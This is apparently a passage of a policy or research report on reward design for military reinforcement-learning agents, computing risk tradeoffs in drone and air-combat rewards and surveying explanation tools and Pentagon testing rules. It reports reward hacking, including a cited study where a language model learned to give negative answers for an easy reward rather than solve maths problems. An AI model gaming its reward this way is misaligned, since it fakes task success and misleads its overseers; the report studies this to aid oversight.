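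Designers can also check for loopholes. If a policy behaves oddly, they can compare the episode's return with the return of the same episode without the odd behavior. If the odd version earns more, the reward probably has a loophole. The audit found no catastrophic loopholes, perhaps because designers had already removed them by trial and error. All eight research teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward until the trained car behaved acceptably. Knox and colleagues warn that a reward tuned this way may fit only one algorithm and one length of training.

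Designers should also look for outcomes that a reward leaves out, such as passenger comfort, and outcomes that it counts twice. Penalties for collisions and for repair costs, for example, both count damage to the car. Combat rewards often count the same success several times. In the default StarCraft reward described by Samvelyan and colleagues, the shot that kills the last enemy earns points for the damage, the kill and the victory.

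The last check is for a full description of the problem, including the discount factor, the length of a step and the conditions that end an episode. Only one of the ten closely examined publications gave one.

### Indifference points in simulated combat

In combat, the good outcome can be an attack that destroys an enemy, and the bad outcome can be an attack in which the attacker is lost. The safe outcome is then not attacking, which has a return of 0. The combat studies did not publish indifference points, so the percentages below were calculated for this report from the studies' published rewards, without discounting or shaping.

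The fight policy of Selmonaj and colleagues receives between 1 and 2 for a kill and −2 for the loss of its own aircraft. For a kill worth 1.5, the calculation is

1.5p − 2(1 − p) = 0

so p is 2 / 3.5, or about 57%. At that success rate, the aircraft would win four such fights for every three in which it was lost. The last column of the table shows how many losses cancel the reward for one kill.

| Reward function | Enemy destroyed | Own unit lost | Indifference point | Losses per kill |
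|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss fight policy, lowest kill reward | +1 | −2 | 67% | 0.5 |
| Swiss fight policy, middle kill reward | +1.5 | −2 | 57% | 0.75 |
| Swiss fight policy, highest kill reward | +2 | −2 | 50% | 1 |
| Swiss commander policy | +1 | −1 | 50% | 1 |
| Swiss attack policy in three dimensions | about +10 | −5 | 33% | 2 |
| Swiss commander policy in three dimensions | +1 to +5 | −5 | 83% to 50% | 0.2 to 1 |
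| TigerClaw in StarCraft II | +10 | −10 | 50% | 1 |
| TigerClaw in OpSim | +1 | −1 | 50% | 1 |
| SMAC with optional penalty, equal units | full value | half value | 33% | 2 |
| SMAC by default | full value | 0 | 0% | no limit |

The rewards at the two levels of the Swiss system favor different amounts of risk. If an attack has a 53% chance of success and a kill earns 1.5, the commander policy's reward favors ordering the attack, but the fight policy's reward favors holding back. In the three-dimensional version, the difference is larger and the attack policy is rewarded for taking more risk than the commander policy. The attack policy's reward favors any fight with a better than one in three chance of success, while the commander policy should order only fights with at least a 50% chance. Someone who read only the commander policy's reward in this version would underestimate the risks that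 the aircraft are trained to take once an attack begins.

The 2023 version has no penalty for losing its own aircraft, so the fight policy's indifference point is 0% if the aircraft has nothing more to gain by surviving. If the aircraft could expect to earn another 0.75 later in the fight, the indifference point for a kill worth 1.5 rises to 33%.

Selmonaj and colleagues wanted a loss to outweigh a kill, and wrote that it would be counterproductive if kills and penalties still added up to a positive total. Their penalty of 2 for being shot down outweighs any single kill worth less than 2. But an aircraft that destroys two enemies at 1.5 each and is then shot down still ends with +1. It also ends with +1 if it destroys the same two enemies and survives, but destroys its own teammate.

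Knox and colleagues compare a reward's indifference point with the risk that people would accept. The published combat reward designs do not include a commander's acceptable risk, but the formula can be rearranged to calculate a penalty from one. If a commander would risk an aircraft only with at least a 90% chance of success, and a kill earns 1.5, the penalty for losing the aircraft should be 1.5 × 0.9 / 0.1 = 13.5. At 95%, it should be 28.5. As with cars, penalties this large could teach an untrained aircraft to avoid every fight.

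### What counts as the safe choice

An aircraft that declines to attack is less safe than a parked car because it may still be shot down. If that happens 30% of the time, not attacking has an expected value of −0.6 under the fight policy's reward, and the indifference point for a kill worth 1.5 falls from 57% to 40%.

In TigerClaw, a platoon also earns 10 for crossing the riverbed. Suppose it can cross safely and then attack an enemy platoon, which brings its total to 20 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Attacking has a higher expected reward than staying behind for 0 if there is any chance of success, but a higher expected reward than crossing and holding position for 10 only if the chance of success is above 50%.

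Penalties for delay also discourage caution. The OpSim reward of Goecks and colleagues includes a distance penalty, under which a unit 10 km from the goal loses 0.5 by waiting five steps for a safer opportunity. If attacking at once takes no time, it needs only a 25% chance of success to be as good as waiting. If the wait is ten steps, any chance of success is enough.

*Two-Bridge* (2026), a StarCraft II benchmark, gives a team 25 for winning by navigation, 10 for winning by combat, −10 for losing in combat and −15 for running out of time. It also subtracts 0.05 for each point of health the team loses. A team that cannot win in time can therefore score higher by being wiped out than by surviving until time runs out, but only if it has fewer than 100 points of health left or does enough damage to compensate.

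All these rewards subtract points in proportion to losses, so attacks with the same average losses get the same average penalty, however those losses are distributed. Under TigerClaw's reward, an attack that always loses two platoons is penalized 20 points. An attack that usually loses none but loses ten platoons one time in five is also penalized 20 points on average. Many commanders would not consider these attacks equivalent. Knox and colleagues describe the same problem with rewards for progress, which give the same average score to a car that always stops halfway and one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest.

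For some rewards, nobody outside the research team can calculate an indifference point. Li and Li, for example, don't publish the value of β, their penalty for a stranded drone. Ignoring the battery bonus, one more step of work is worth a 10% risk of stranding the drone if β is 10, and a 1% risk if β is 100.

Fu and Yang (2026), in *Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat*, trained a simulated drone to reach a target area without being detected. They list a reward for arrival and penalties for detection, leaving the area and staying under attack too long, but don't give their values, so the risks can only be calculated relative to the arrival reward. With their discount factor of 0.99, a 20-step detour reduces the value of the arrival reward by about 18%. If the detour avoids five steps within an enemy's detection range, it increases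 the total discounted reward only if the penalty per step exceeds about 4% of the arrival reward, ignoring the reward for getting closer.

Their system also combines three policies trained with different versions of the reward. At each step, it takes the action with the largest estimated advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average. Multiplying all of one policy's rewards by ten would not change which actions are best for that policy, but it would also multiply its advantages by ten, so the system would choose that policy's actions more often. The drone reached its target in 88% of 50 simulated missions, but it is impossible to calculate how much exposure an arrival was worth without the reward values.

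### A reward with weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3

Even a reward with printed weights can be misleading. In *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat*, Li, Liu and Gao (2026) trained two simulated aircraft to fight two others with missiles from beyond visual range. A fight lasts up to 15 minutes. At each step, an aircraft receives

r = 0.3 × result + 0.4 × advantage + 0.3 × threat

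The result, counted only at the end, is 1,000 for a victory, −1,000 for a defeat and 0 for a draw. The advantage lies between 0 and 1 at every step and is highest when the aircraft flies directly toward a nearby enemy. The threat is 0 unless a missile is approaching, and falls toward −1 as the missile gets closer.

Positioning has the largest weight, and winning has the same weight as avoiding missiles. The weights alone don't show how much each term matters, because victory adds 300 once, while good positioning adds up to 0.4 at every step. The relative importance of the two depends on how many steps a fight has, and the paper doesn't give the length of a step. The table shows the largest possible contributions over a full 15 minutes, before discounting.

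| Time between decisions | Steps | Victory | Positioning, at most | Missile threat, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 90 | +300 | +36 | −27 |
| 1 second | 900 | +300 | +360 | −270 |
| 0.1 seconds | 9,000 | +300 | +3,600 | −2,700 |

Positioning can contribute more than victory if the aircraft makes decisions more often than every 1.2 seconds. Its actions include turns of 30° or 60°, which suggests that decisions are several seconds apart. In that case victory contributes more, even though positioning has the largest weight listed.

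The weights also depend on the units. If the result were scored as 1 for a victory and −1 for a defeat, a weight of 300 would produce the same reward. The formula's weights would then be 300, 0.4 and 0.3, making it clear that positioning is not the top priority.

*Growing Action Spaces* (2019), which trained StarCraft units, avoids this confusion. Its reward divides damage by the enemy's total starting health and kills by the number of enemies. If the enemies don't recover health, a complete victory earns 1 for damage, 4 for kills and 8 for winning, so the weights are shares of a total of 13 before discounting. The designers chose them so that damage could never earn more than victory.

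Positioning rewards also change how much risk is worth taking in air combat. Suppose ten minutes remain and an aircraft decides once per second. It can keep its nose on the enemy at a distance that earns about 0.24 per step, which adds up to 146 by the end of a draw. Attacking would immediately lead to victory or defeat. Without the positioning reward, the indifference point would be 50%. With it, the aircraft needs a 74% chance:

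(146 + 300) / 600 = 0.74

With ten decisions per second, avoiding the decisive attack would earn about 1,460, more than any victory would. With one decision every ten seconds, the indifference point would be about 52%.

Such long stretches of good positioning are probably rare. The battlefield is 200 km long. Two aircraft that start at opposite ends and fly toward each other at their initial speed of 180 m/s meet after about nine minutes. After about 1,000 episodes, the trained aircraft had won about 90% of their recent training fights, so the positioning reward did not prevent them from winning.

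Discounting could shift the balance again, but Li, Liu and Gao don't report their discount factor. With one decision per second and a discount factor of 0.99, a victory after 15 minutes adds about 0.04 to the return at the start of the fight, while perfect positioning throughout adds almost 40. With a discount factor of 0.999, the victory adds about 122 and the positioning about 237.

The small rewards also influence which policies training keeps. Every 20 episodes, the algorithm tests five altered copies of the current policy in ten fights each. It blends the best copy into the main policy if the team's average return is more than 5 points higher. If both aircraft receive the result reward, turning one draw in ten into a victory raises the average by 60 before discounting. But a copy can also pass the test without winning more often, because 13 more steps of perfect positioning per fight,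 counted over both aircraft, raise the average by 5.2.

The reward has no separate penalty for losing an aircraft, so a victory with one survivor earns the same 300 as a victory with two. If time runs out, the side with more survivors wins, so the risk worth taking depends on how many aircraft each side has left. Suppose each side has one aircraft shortly before the end, and an attack will destroy one of them. Ignoring the smaller rewards, attacking raises a team's expected reward only if it has a better than 50% chance of winning the exchange. A team that leads by two aircraft to one at that point will win without attacking, so it has no reason to take the risk. The trailing team will lose if it does not attack, so it can accept any odds.

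The definition of victory can hide a tradeoff in drone defense, too. In one simulated fight described by Wu and colleagues, the pursuers won by capturing more than half of the evaders, though another evader was still approaching the guarded area. That definition would not suit the defense of something a single drone could destroy.

### Why behavior can differ from the indifference point

An indifference point shows which decision would maximize a simplified return. Shaping rewards, discounting and the frequency of events can all change the calculation, and training may not produce the policy with the highest return.

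The Swiss commander policy, for example, receives an extra 0.1 for ordering an attack from a good firing position. This lowers its indifference point from 50% to 45%. If the aircraft stays in that position and the policy repeats the order five times, the bonuses total 0.5 before discounting, and the indifference point falls to 25%.

Discounting changes the indifference point when success and failure come at different times. Suppose a kill is immediate, but a failed attack leads to the aircraft's loss ten steps later. With the Swiss discount factor of 0.95, the penalty of 2 shrinks to about 1.2. For a kill worth 1.5, the indifference point falls from 57% to 44%.

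Some penalties reflect how often an event happens more than how bad it is. Selmonaj and colleagues set the penalty for leaving the area at −5 because they expected exits to be rarer than other losses and still wanted them to influence training. Being shot down by an enemy carries a penalty of −2, although the aircraft is lost in both cases. Under the fight policy's reward, a 40% risk of leaving the area therefore has the same expected penalty as certain destruction by an enemy (0.4 × −5 = −2). A commander who read the penalties as values would conclude that losing an aircraft by leaving the area was two and a half times as bad as losing it to an enemy.

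Even when the reward calculation is right, imperfectly trained agents may not behave as it predicts. Selmonaj and colleagues found that most of their aircraft's remaining defeats in three-against-three fights came from head-on encounters in which both sides fired and were equally likely to destroy each other. For any kill worth less than 2, such an exchange has a negative expected reward, so an aircraft should avoid it if it can do so safely. The aircraft may have had no safe way out, or may not have learned to avoid these encounters. In TigerClaw, too, agents trained with identical rewards suffered very different losses.

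### When the sum of rewards is exploitable

The October 2026 experiments of Li, Woo and colleagues, mentioned earlier, showed that language models can exploit a sum of sensible rewards. They also prove this for a simplified choice between two actions. In the simplest case, one action always earns an easy reward of 1, and the other earns a hard reward of 1 with probability ρ. The expected rewards are 1 for the easy action and ρ for the hard one, so training ends with the easy action unless the hard one always succeeds. If only the hard task has real value, the policy maximizes the total reward without doing anything useful.

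Giving a hard reward more weight does not always stop a model from pursuing an easy one instead. Li, Woo and colleagues trained a small model on mathematics problems, with a weight of 0.9 on correct answers (the hard reward) and 0.1 on negative numbers (the easy one). With these weights, the hard action is better whenever it succeeds more than 11% of the time. The model still learned to give negative answers almost every time, and only 2% to 3% of its answers were correct, compared with 31% after training on correctness alone.

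The collapsed model earned a weighted sum of at most about 0.13 per answer, while the model trained only on correctness would have earned about 0.28. The training method compares several answers to the same problem and divides the differences in reward by their standard deviation. If none of the answers is correct, only the easy reward differs, and the division cancels its small weight, so the easy reward had its full effect on hard problems. A larger model with the same reward weights avoided the collapse on this task but collapsed when the easy reward was for brevity.

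The proof covers only single decisions and one training method, so it does not show that drones or aircraft will fail in the same way. However, the air-combat reward of Li, Liu and Gao also combines an easy goal, flying toward an enemy, with a hard one, winning. Li, Woo and colleagues propose counting the easy reward only when the main task succeeds. In air combat, aircraft would then get no reward for positioning in a draw or defeat, which would remove the incentive to stall for a draw. But untrained aircraft would have to win by chance before they received any positive reward, which is the problem dense rewards are meant to solve.

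## Why trained policies hide their tradeoffs and what can reveal them

A commander can calculate indifference points by hand from a published reward function, but not from the trained policy alone. Even with the full reward function, the commander may misjudge how the policy behaves. The tradeoffs become harder to see at several stages between writing the reward and carrying out the mission, although a planner with explicit weights has weaknesses at the same stages.

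### How a tradeoff drops out of sight

A reward function assigns values to individual events, while a commander cares about how missions turn out. Even in a simple game, the values can be a poor guide to the outcome. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with a reward of 1 for an ordinary pill, 5 for a power pill and 20 to 160 for a ghost. The agent trained on these values concentrated on ordinary pills, the least valuable items, because the maze contains so many of them. The researchers had to study several full games to find out what their agents preferred.

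Explicit weights can also mislead, because their effect depends on the hit probabilities and the other jobs. In the earlier three-drone example, a commander who doubled the first target's value from 10 to 20 would see no change in the plan, because the threshold for sending a second drone is about 20.8. The planner's advantage is that the commander can then try 21 and see the new plan at once.

Behavior also depends on the simulator, the opponents and the discount factor, none of which are part of the reward. In one small simulated battle, the discount factor determined whether a force massed or split up. An aircraft that attacks at every opportunity may have learned to do so because the reward gave too little weight to losing aircraft or because its training opponents were easy to beat, and it flies the same way in either case.

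A planner relies on similar assumptions, such as the 0.6 probability that one drone hits the first target, and a wrong probability leads to a bad plan. But the planner stores the probability separately from the target's value, so a commander who doubts the probability can correct it without changing the value. A trained network combines the two into one estimate, so an estimate of 6 for attacking could mean a target worth 10 with a 60% chance of success or one worth 20 with a 30% chance.

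Training finds only an approximation of the best policy. Nobody could have predicted from TigerClaw's reward how much losses would differ between the agents trained on it. Planners also approximate on large problems, where many stop searching before they find the best plan. Three identical drones and three jobs allow ten assignments, but 20 identical drones and ten jobs allow about ten million. Still, a planner can score its plan with the stated weights, and some methods also calculate a limit on how far that score can be from the best possible, which trained policies normally lack.

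During the mission, the network outputs an action without comparing the alternatives in mission terms. With value-based methods, anyone with access to the numbers assigned to each action can see how strongly the policy prefers one action to another. But *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) points out that these single numbers don't show the advantages and disadvantages behind the preference.

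Other systems provide even less information about their tradeoffs. Drones trained with a central critic fly without it, and the remaining network may output only probabilities for its actions. A 90% probability for attacking means the network would choose to attack 90% of the time, but the attack's chance of success could be much lower.

A commander who wants different priorities usually needs a new policy, which means editing the reward, repeating the training and testing the result. Designers can train several policies in advance, as Lockheed did with its aggressive and conservative shooters. But covering every combination of two reward weights with five settings each requires 25 policies, and four such weights require 625.

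A commander can test a planner's tradeoffs by changing a weight and comparing the resulting plans. Doing the same with a trained policy requires additional tools. The planner's advantage is limited, because explicit weights don't guarantee that anyone understands a plan, and a trained network may also contain useful estimates.

### Separate estimates for each reward

Reward decomposition is one such tool. It applies when the reward is a sum of terms, for example for targets, area and losses. During training, the system learns a separate value estimate for each term, and the estimates add up to the expected return of action a in state s:

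Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₙ(s, a)

The policy still chooses the action with the largest sum, but a person can now compare two actions term by term. Suppose drones B and C are on their way to the first and second targets, and drone A can either watch the area or join B. Without discounting, accurate estimates would match the planner's calculation:

| Reward term | A watches the area | A joins the attack | Difference |
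|---|---|---|---|
| First target | 6.0 | 8.4 | +2.4 |
| Second target | 4.8 | 4.8 | 0 |
| Area | 4.0 | 0 | −4.0 |
| Drones lost | −1.5 | −2.5 | −1.0 |
| Total | 13.3 | 10.7 | −2.6 |

An ordinary value network would output only the last row. The commander can see from the other rows that watching the area is worth more than the better chance of hitting the first target, even before counting the extra losses from attacking. Dividing the row for losses by −5, the reward for losing a drone, gives the expected number of drones lost, which is 0.3 if A watches and 0.5 if it attacks.

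With discounting, that division no longer works. If the losses come 100 steps later and the discount factor is 0.99, the −2.5 shrinks to about −0.9, and the division gives 0.18 lost drones instead of 0.5. There is also no row for a goal that the designers forgot.

The estimates also depend on what the system assumes about later actions. After each step, training moves the estimate for term c toward

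r_c + γQ_c(s′, a*)

Here r_c is the reward just received for that term, s′ is the next state and a* is an action in that state. If a* is the action with the largest sum of estimates across the terms, all the estimates describe the same future. Some versions instead use the best next action for each term separately. The target estimate is then based on the drone continuing to attack, and the area estimate on it continuing to watch, although one drone cannot do both. Septon and colleagues update each term's estimate individually, so their values may have this flaw.

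Reward decomposition suits value-based methods best. PPO's critic usually estimates the return from a situation rather than from each possible action, so producing such a table for the Swiss 3D policies would probably require an additional network.

Many reward functions return only a single number. *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses a large language model to split the code of such a function into named components. Designers can check that the components add up to the original reward, but this check would not catch a misleading name. Milani, Topin and colleagues warn in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that plausible but invalid explanations can create unfounded trust.

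A simpler approach is to record rewards as agents collect them. Kitware's *MIXTAPE*, a tool for multi-agent systems, tracks each reward component during an episode, so users can see when agents favored reaching an objective over engaging enemies. These records cover only the actions the agents took, so a user would also need estimates for the actions they rejected to learn what they gave up.

### Air combat and air traffic control

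*Explainability of AI-driven air combat agent* (Saldiran, Hasanzade and colleagues, 2023), which was funded by the defense company BAE Systems, used reward decomposition to examine a simulated fighter. In a fuller version of the work, one aircraft fought another in two dimensions, with nine possible actions, such as speeding up while turning left. The reward had a weight of 0.4 for pointing at the opponent, 0.4 for being behind it and 0.2 for keeping a suitable distance.

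The separate estimates showed that the agent expected different rewards in mirror-image situations, although it should have expected the same rewards with left and right exchanged. From one starting position, it turned left and closed in on an opponent flying straight, but from the mirror image of that position, it turned right and then failed to close the distance. Twenty seconds into the second run, the distance estimate was higher for speeding up, but the total was higher for slowing down, mainly because of the estimate for being behind the opponent. The researchers suspected that the random starting positions had made the training uneven.

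Finding a fault this way does not show how to repair it. Milani and colleagues note that acting on reward explanations requires further steps, such as tracing an estimate back to the training experiences that shaped it.

The air combat study also calculated which reward made up the largest share of the total estimate. Pointing at the opponent and being behind it had equal weights, but in one set of situations, pointing had the largest share when the aircraft was attacking, defending or meeting its opponent head-on. Being behind did only when neither side had an advantage. The researchers thought a human might have expected being behind to matter more when the aircraft was defending.

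The component with the largest share of the expected reward may not explain why the agent chose an action. If the agent estimates that each of its nine actions will earn 30 points for pointing and between 1 and 5 for distance, pointing makes up most of the total, but distance determines which action is best. In one recorded moment, the agent's estimates were nearly the same for all its actions, including one that would have put it in front of its opponent. The differences between actions are therefore more useful to a commander than the shares. The researchers interpreted the results themselves, and no pilots tested the method.

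In *Explaining Strategic Decisions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Aerial Combat Tactics* (2025), Selmonaj, Antonucci and colleagues adapted several explanation methods to simulated fights between teams of aircraft. They consider the trained agents' lack of explainability a constraint on military use.

Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque plan to add reward decomposition to their civilian air traffic control system, which so far uses saliency maps to show how strongly each input affects a network's output (*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, 2025). Their agent steers one simulated aircraft across a 40-by-40-nautical-mile square with a circular no-fly zone in the middle. It receives a reward of up to 200 for reaching the target, −200 for entering the zone and −50 for touching the edge of the map.

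When the aircraft flew close to the zone, the zone's coordinates had the strongest effect on the output. Mehmeti and colleagues interpret this as a focus on safety. But the zone never moves in the scenario they describe, so the network could learn to avoid it from the aircraft's position alone, and its response to the zone's coordinates may mean little. Their map also measures changes in the highest value estimate, so an input that raised the estimates for all three actions equally would look important without affecting the choice.

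The reward values are more informative about risk than the map is. If we ignore discounting and smaller penalties, trying to pass the zone has a higher expected reward than ending the flight at the edge of the map when the chance of success is above 37.5%. Mehmeti and colleagues did not test the maps on air traffic controllers. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined saliency maps for agents that play Atari games and found them better suited to exploring hypotheses than to explaining behavior.

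### What people learned from explanations

Anderson and colleagues tested explanations of an agent's choices on 124 people who had never taken an AI course. The participants watched the agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four objects at each of 14 decision points. Some saw bars showing separate reward estimates, such as those for damage to enemy and friendly forts. Others saw saliency maps, both kinds of explanation, or neither.

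Participants who saw both reward bars and saliency maps described the agent's decision-making significantly better than those who saw neither. Across all four groups, the reward bars clearly helped, while the evidence that the saliency maps helped was weaker.

Participants who described the agent better did not always predict its actions better. At three of the 14 decisions, the group with both explanations was the worst at predicting what the agent would attack, and the group with neither was the best. The group with both explanations also accounted for 17 of the 27 timeouts, although participants had eight minutes for most decisions, far more than an operator would have in a real engagement.

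The bars also overstated the risk to friendly forces. The agent's estimates included large penalties for harming them, even for many attacks on enemies. It had learned these estimates with Sarsa while it was still choosing some actions at random, and the random actions sometimes hit friendly forces. After training, the random actions stopped but the estimates stayed the same, so the bars reflected a more dangerous policy than the one in use. Only eight participants noticed the problem, all of whom had seen the bars.

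The agent also tended to go on what Anderson and colleagues call "suicide" missions when its health was low, a habit a commander would want to know about before a mission. Most participants did not report it, even after watching the agent for up to two hours. Only 15 mentioned that the agent behaved differently near the end of its life, and ten of them had seen saliency maps.

Septon and colleagues ran two user studies, one with Ms. Pac-Man and one with simulated highway driving. They trained agents with different priorities and asked participants to identify those priorities. Reward decomposition helped more than a selection of the agent's most decisive moments. When the priorities differed only slightly, participants did better when they saw both.

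Explaining a team is harder than explaining a single agent, because people also need to understand how the agents divide the work. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) reports two user studies on this problem. In one, 20 participants recruited through university mailing lists answered questions about coordination better with a new type of summary of what the agents would do than with separate flowcharts for each agent. They rated the new summary slightly more complete, but their other ratings did not differ significantly.

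Military pilots have said that they need explanations of agents' behavior, but so far they have said less about whether such explanations work. Swedish researchers surveyed 25 experienced fighter and test pilots about computer-controlled aircraft for training. The pilots considered it highly important in every phase of training that someone be able to explain an agent's behavior afterward, such as why it fired a missile. The survey did not test any explanations.

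In a small trial, the same researchers had three simulator engineers fly alongside trained agents to intercept intruders. Two of the engineers were also pilots, though not fighter pilots. Their main complaint was that an agent might not immediately switch targets when a human was already pursuing the same one. They thought a text or voice message giving each agent's current target would help. A human teammate could use such a message to decide what to do next, but not to learn anything about the agents' rewards.

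Research on explainable reinforcement learning has grown quickly. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviewed more than 250 papers. Explanations of what would have to change in a situation for the agent to act differently remain rare. A commander might ask for one, for example to learn how heavily defended a target would have to be before the drones left it alone.

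### Preferences as an input

A policy can also learn to follow preferences that a user sets later. Källström and Heintz, in *Agent Coordination in Air Combat Simulation using Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried this in a simulator used for training Swedish pilots. One aircraft attacks a target protected by an air defense system, and a second aircraft jams the defenders' radar. The jamming works best if both aircraft line up with the target before they come within range, but lining up takes time. Each aircraft receives

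r = θ × time + (1 − θ) × safety + approach

The time term is −1 for every second. The safety term penalizes the aircraft for being out of formation and rewards them for lining up. The approach term, which does not depend on θ, rewards them for getting closer to the target. Before each training episode, the researchers drew θ at random between 0.2 and 0.8 and gave it to the policy as an extra input. After training, a user can change θ to get different behavior from the same network.

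The table shows averages over 1,000 simulated missions for each setting. The flight times are based on the assumption that the published time scores combine the times of both aircraft, since no mission could last longer than 300 seconds.

| θ | Average flight time | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 198 seconds | −358 |
| 0.5 | 175 seconds | −400 |
| 0.8 | 170 seconds | −485 |

Raising θ from 0.2 to 0.8 made time 16 times as valuable relative to safety but shortened the flights by only about 14%. The increase from 0.2 to 0.5 saved 23 seconds and lowered the safety score by 41 points. Going from 0.5 to 0.8 saved only 5 more seconds and lowered the score by another 86 points. A commander with only a slider for θ would not know this, so the slider should come with a table of measured results.

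Moving the slider may also barely change the policy's behavior. When Källström and Heintz trained a second pair of aircraft with an algorithm designed for single agents, the same change in θ shortened the flights by less than 5 seconds.

The safety score measures formation and alignment, not the probability that an aircraft survives, so no value of θ corresponds to a known risk of being shot down. A weighted sum also cannot express every preference. Later work in the same line of research suggests that a fighter pilot may put safety first until the chance of survival reaches a certain level, and only then consider other goals. Designers also have to anticipate each preference before training, so a commander could not use θ to keep the aircraft away from a town.

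Källström and Heintz tested only software and left experiments with people in simulators to future work.

### Editing a finished policy

*Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (Das, Chiu and colleagues, June 2026) presents a way to add a preference to a policy after training. The original policy flies eight simulated quadrotors to their goals around obstacles. The method leaves this network unchanged and edits its activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates between observations and rotor commands.

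At each step, the method intercepts 30 activations. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, translates them into features, of which only a few are active at a time. The researchers select the features that correlate most with the behavior they want to change. A small steering policy then adjusts each selected feature:

new feature = m × old feature + c

It sets m between 0.5 and 10 and c between −0.1 and 0.1, depending on the drone's situation. The autoencoder converts the features back into activations, and the original network calculates the rotor commands from them.

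Das and colleagues tested three new behaviors, each in 1,000 simulated environments:

| New behavior | Measure | Original policy | Edited policy | Flights without collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a set velocity | Average error (m/s) | 0.322 | 0.085 | 99.0% before, 98.7% after |
| Flying in a square formation | Relative error | 0.280 | 0.086 | 99.5% before, 98.5% after |
| Avoiding surveillance cameras | Sightings per episode | 3,597 | 1,151 | 99.1% before, 96.5% after |

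The edited policy kept more of its old skills than a policy the team retrained for formation flying. The retrained policy avoided collisions in 93.5% of episodes and had a larger formation error. Editing all 30 activations directly, without the autoencoder, worked much worse.

The camera results show a new tradeoff. Sightings fell by about two thirds, but the share of episodes with a collision rose from 0.9% to 3.5%. In one example with many cameras, the drones avoided all sightings, but some stopped short of their goals.

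The steering policy has its own reward, which penalizes being in a camera's view, getting close to a camera, being far from the goal and crashing. Somebody chose the size of each penalty, and those choices influence how many collisions the drones risk to avoid being seen. The method therefore lets designers change a finished policy but does not show a commander that tradeoff. Each new behavior also needs its own reward and round of training.

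The selected features don't necessarily show what the policy prioritizes, either. The original policy had never encountered cameras, so Das and colleagues found no direct measure of camera avoidance in its activations. Instead, they used features related to sideways movement, speed and distance from obstacles.

The team also flew the formation behavior on four small Crazyflie drones. They gave no formal safety guarantee for the edited policy and did not test whether an operator could understand or direct the edits.

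### What US policy asks for

The Pentagon's 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 required autonomous weapons to have an interface that trained operators could readily understand. The interface had to show the system's status and give operators clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A drone swarm's interface could meet these requirements by showing each drone's target and fuel level, without showing how many drones the policy would risk for a target.

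The directive's testing requirements are more relevant to hidden tradeoffs. Developers had to test weapons under realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt. The weapons had to complete engagements within a time frame and area consistent with the intentions of commanders and operators, or else stop or request further input. Tests can measure how many drones a policy loses per target without anyone having to interpret its network. But nobody can judge whether that number matches the commander's intentions until someone states how many losses are acceptable.

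The directive also called for new tests when machine learning changed how a system operated. This rule clearly covers a retrained policy. A policy with an adjustable preference is harder to classify, because its behavior changes while the network stays the same. Källström and Heintz measured three values of θ, but a user could choose any value in between. Activation editing also leaves the original network unchanged, but the higher collision rate in the camera tests is a good reason to test the edited policy as a new one.
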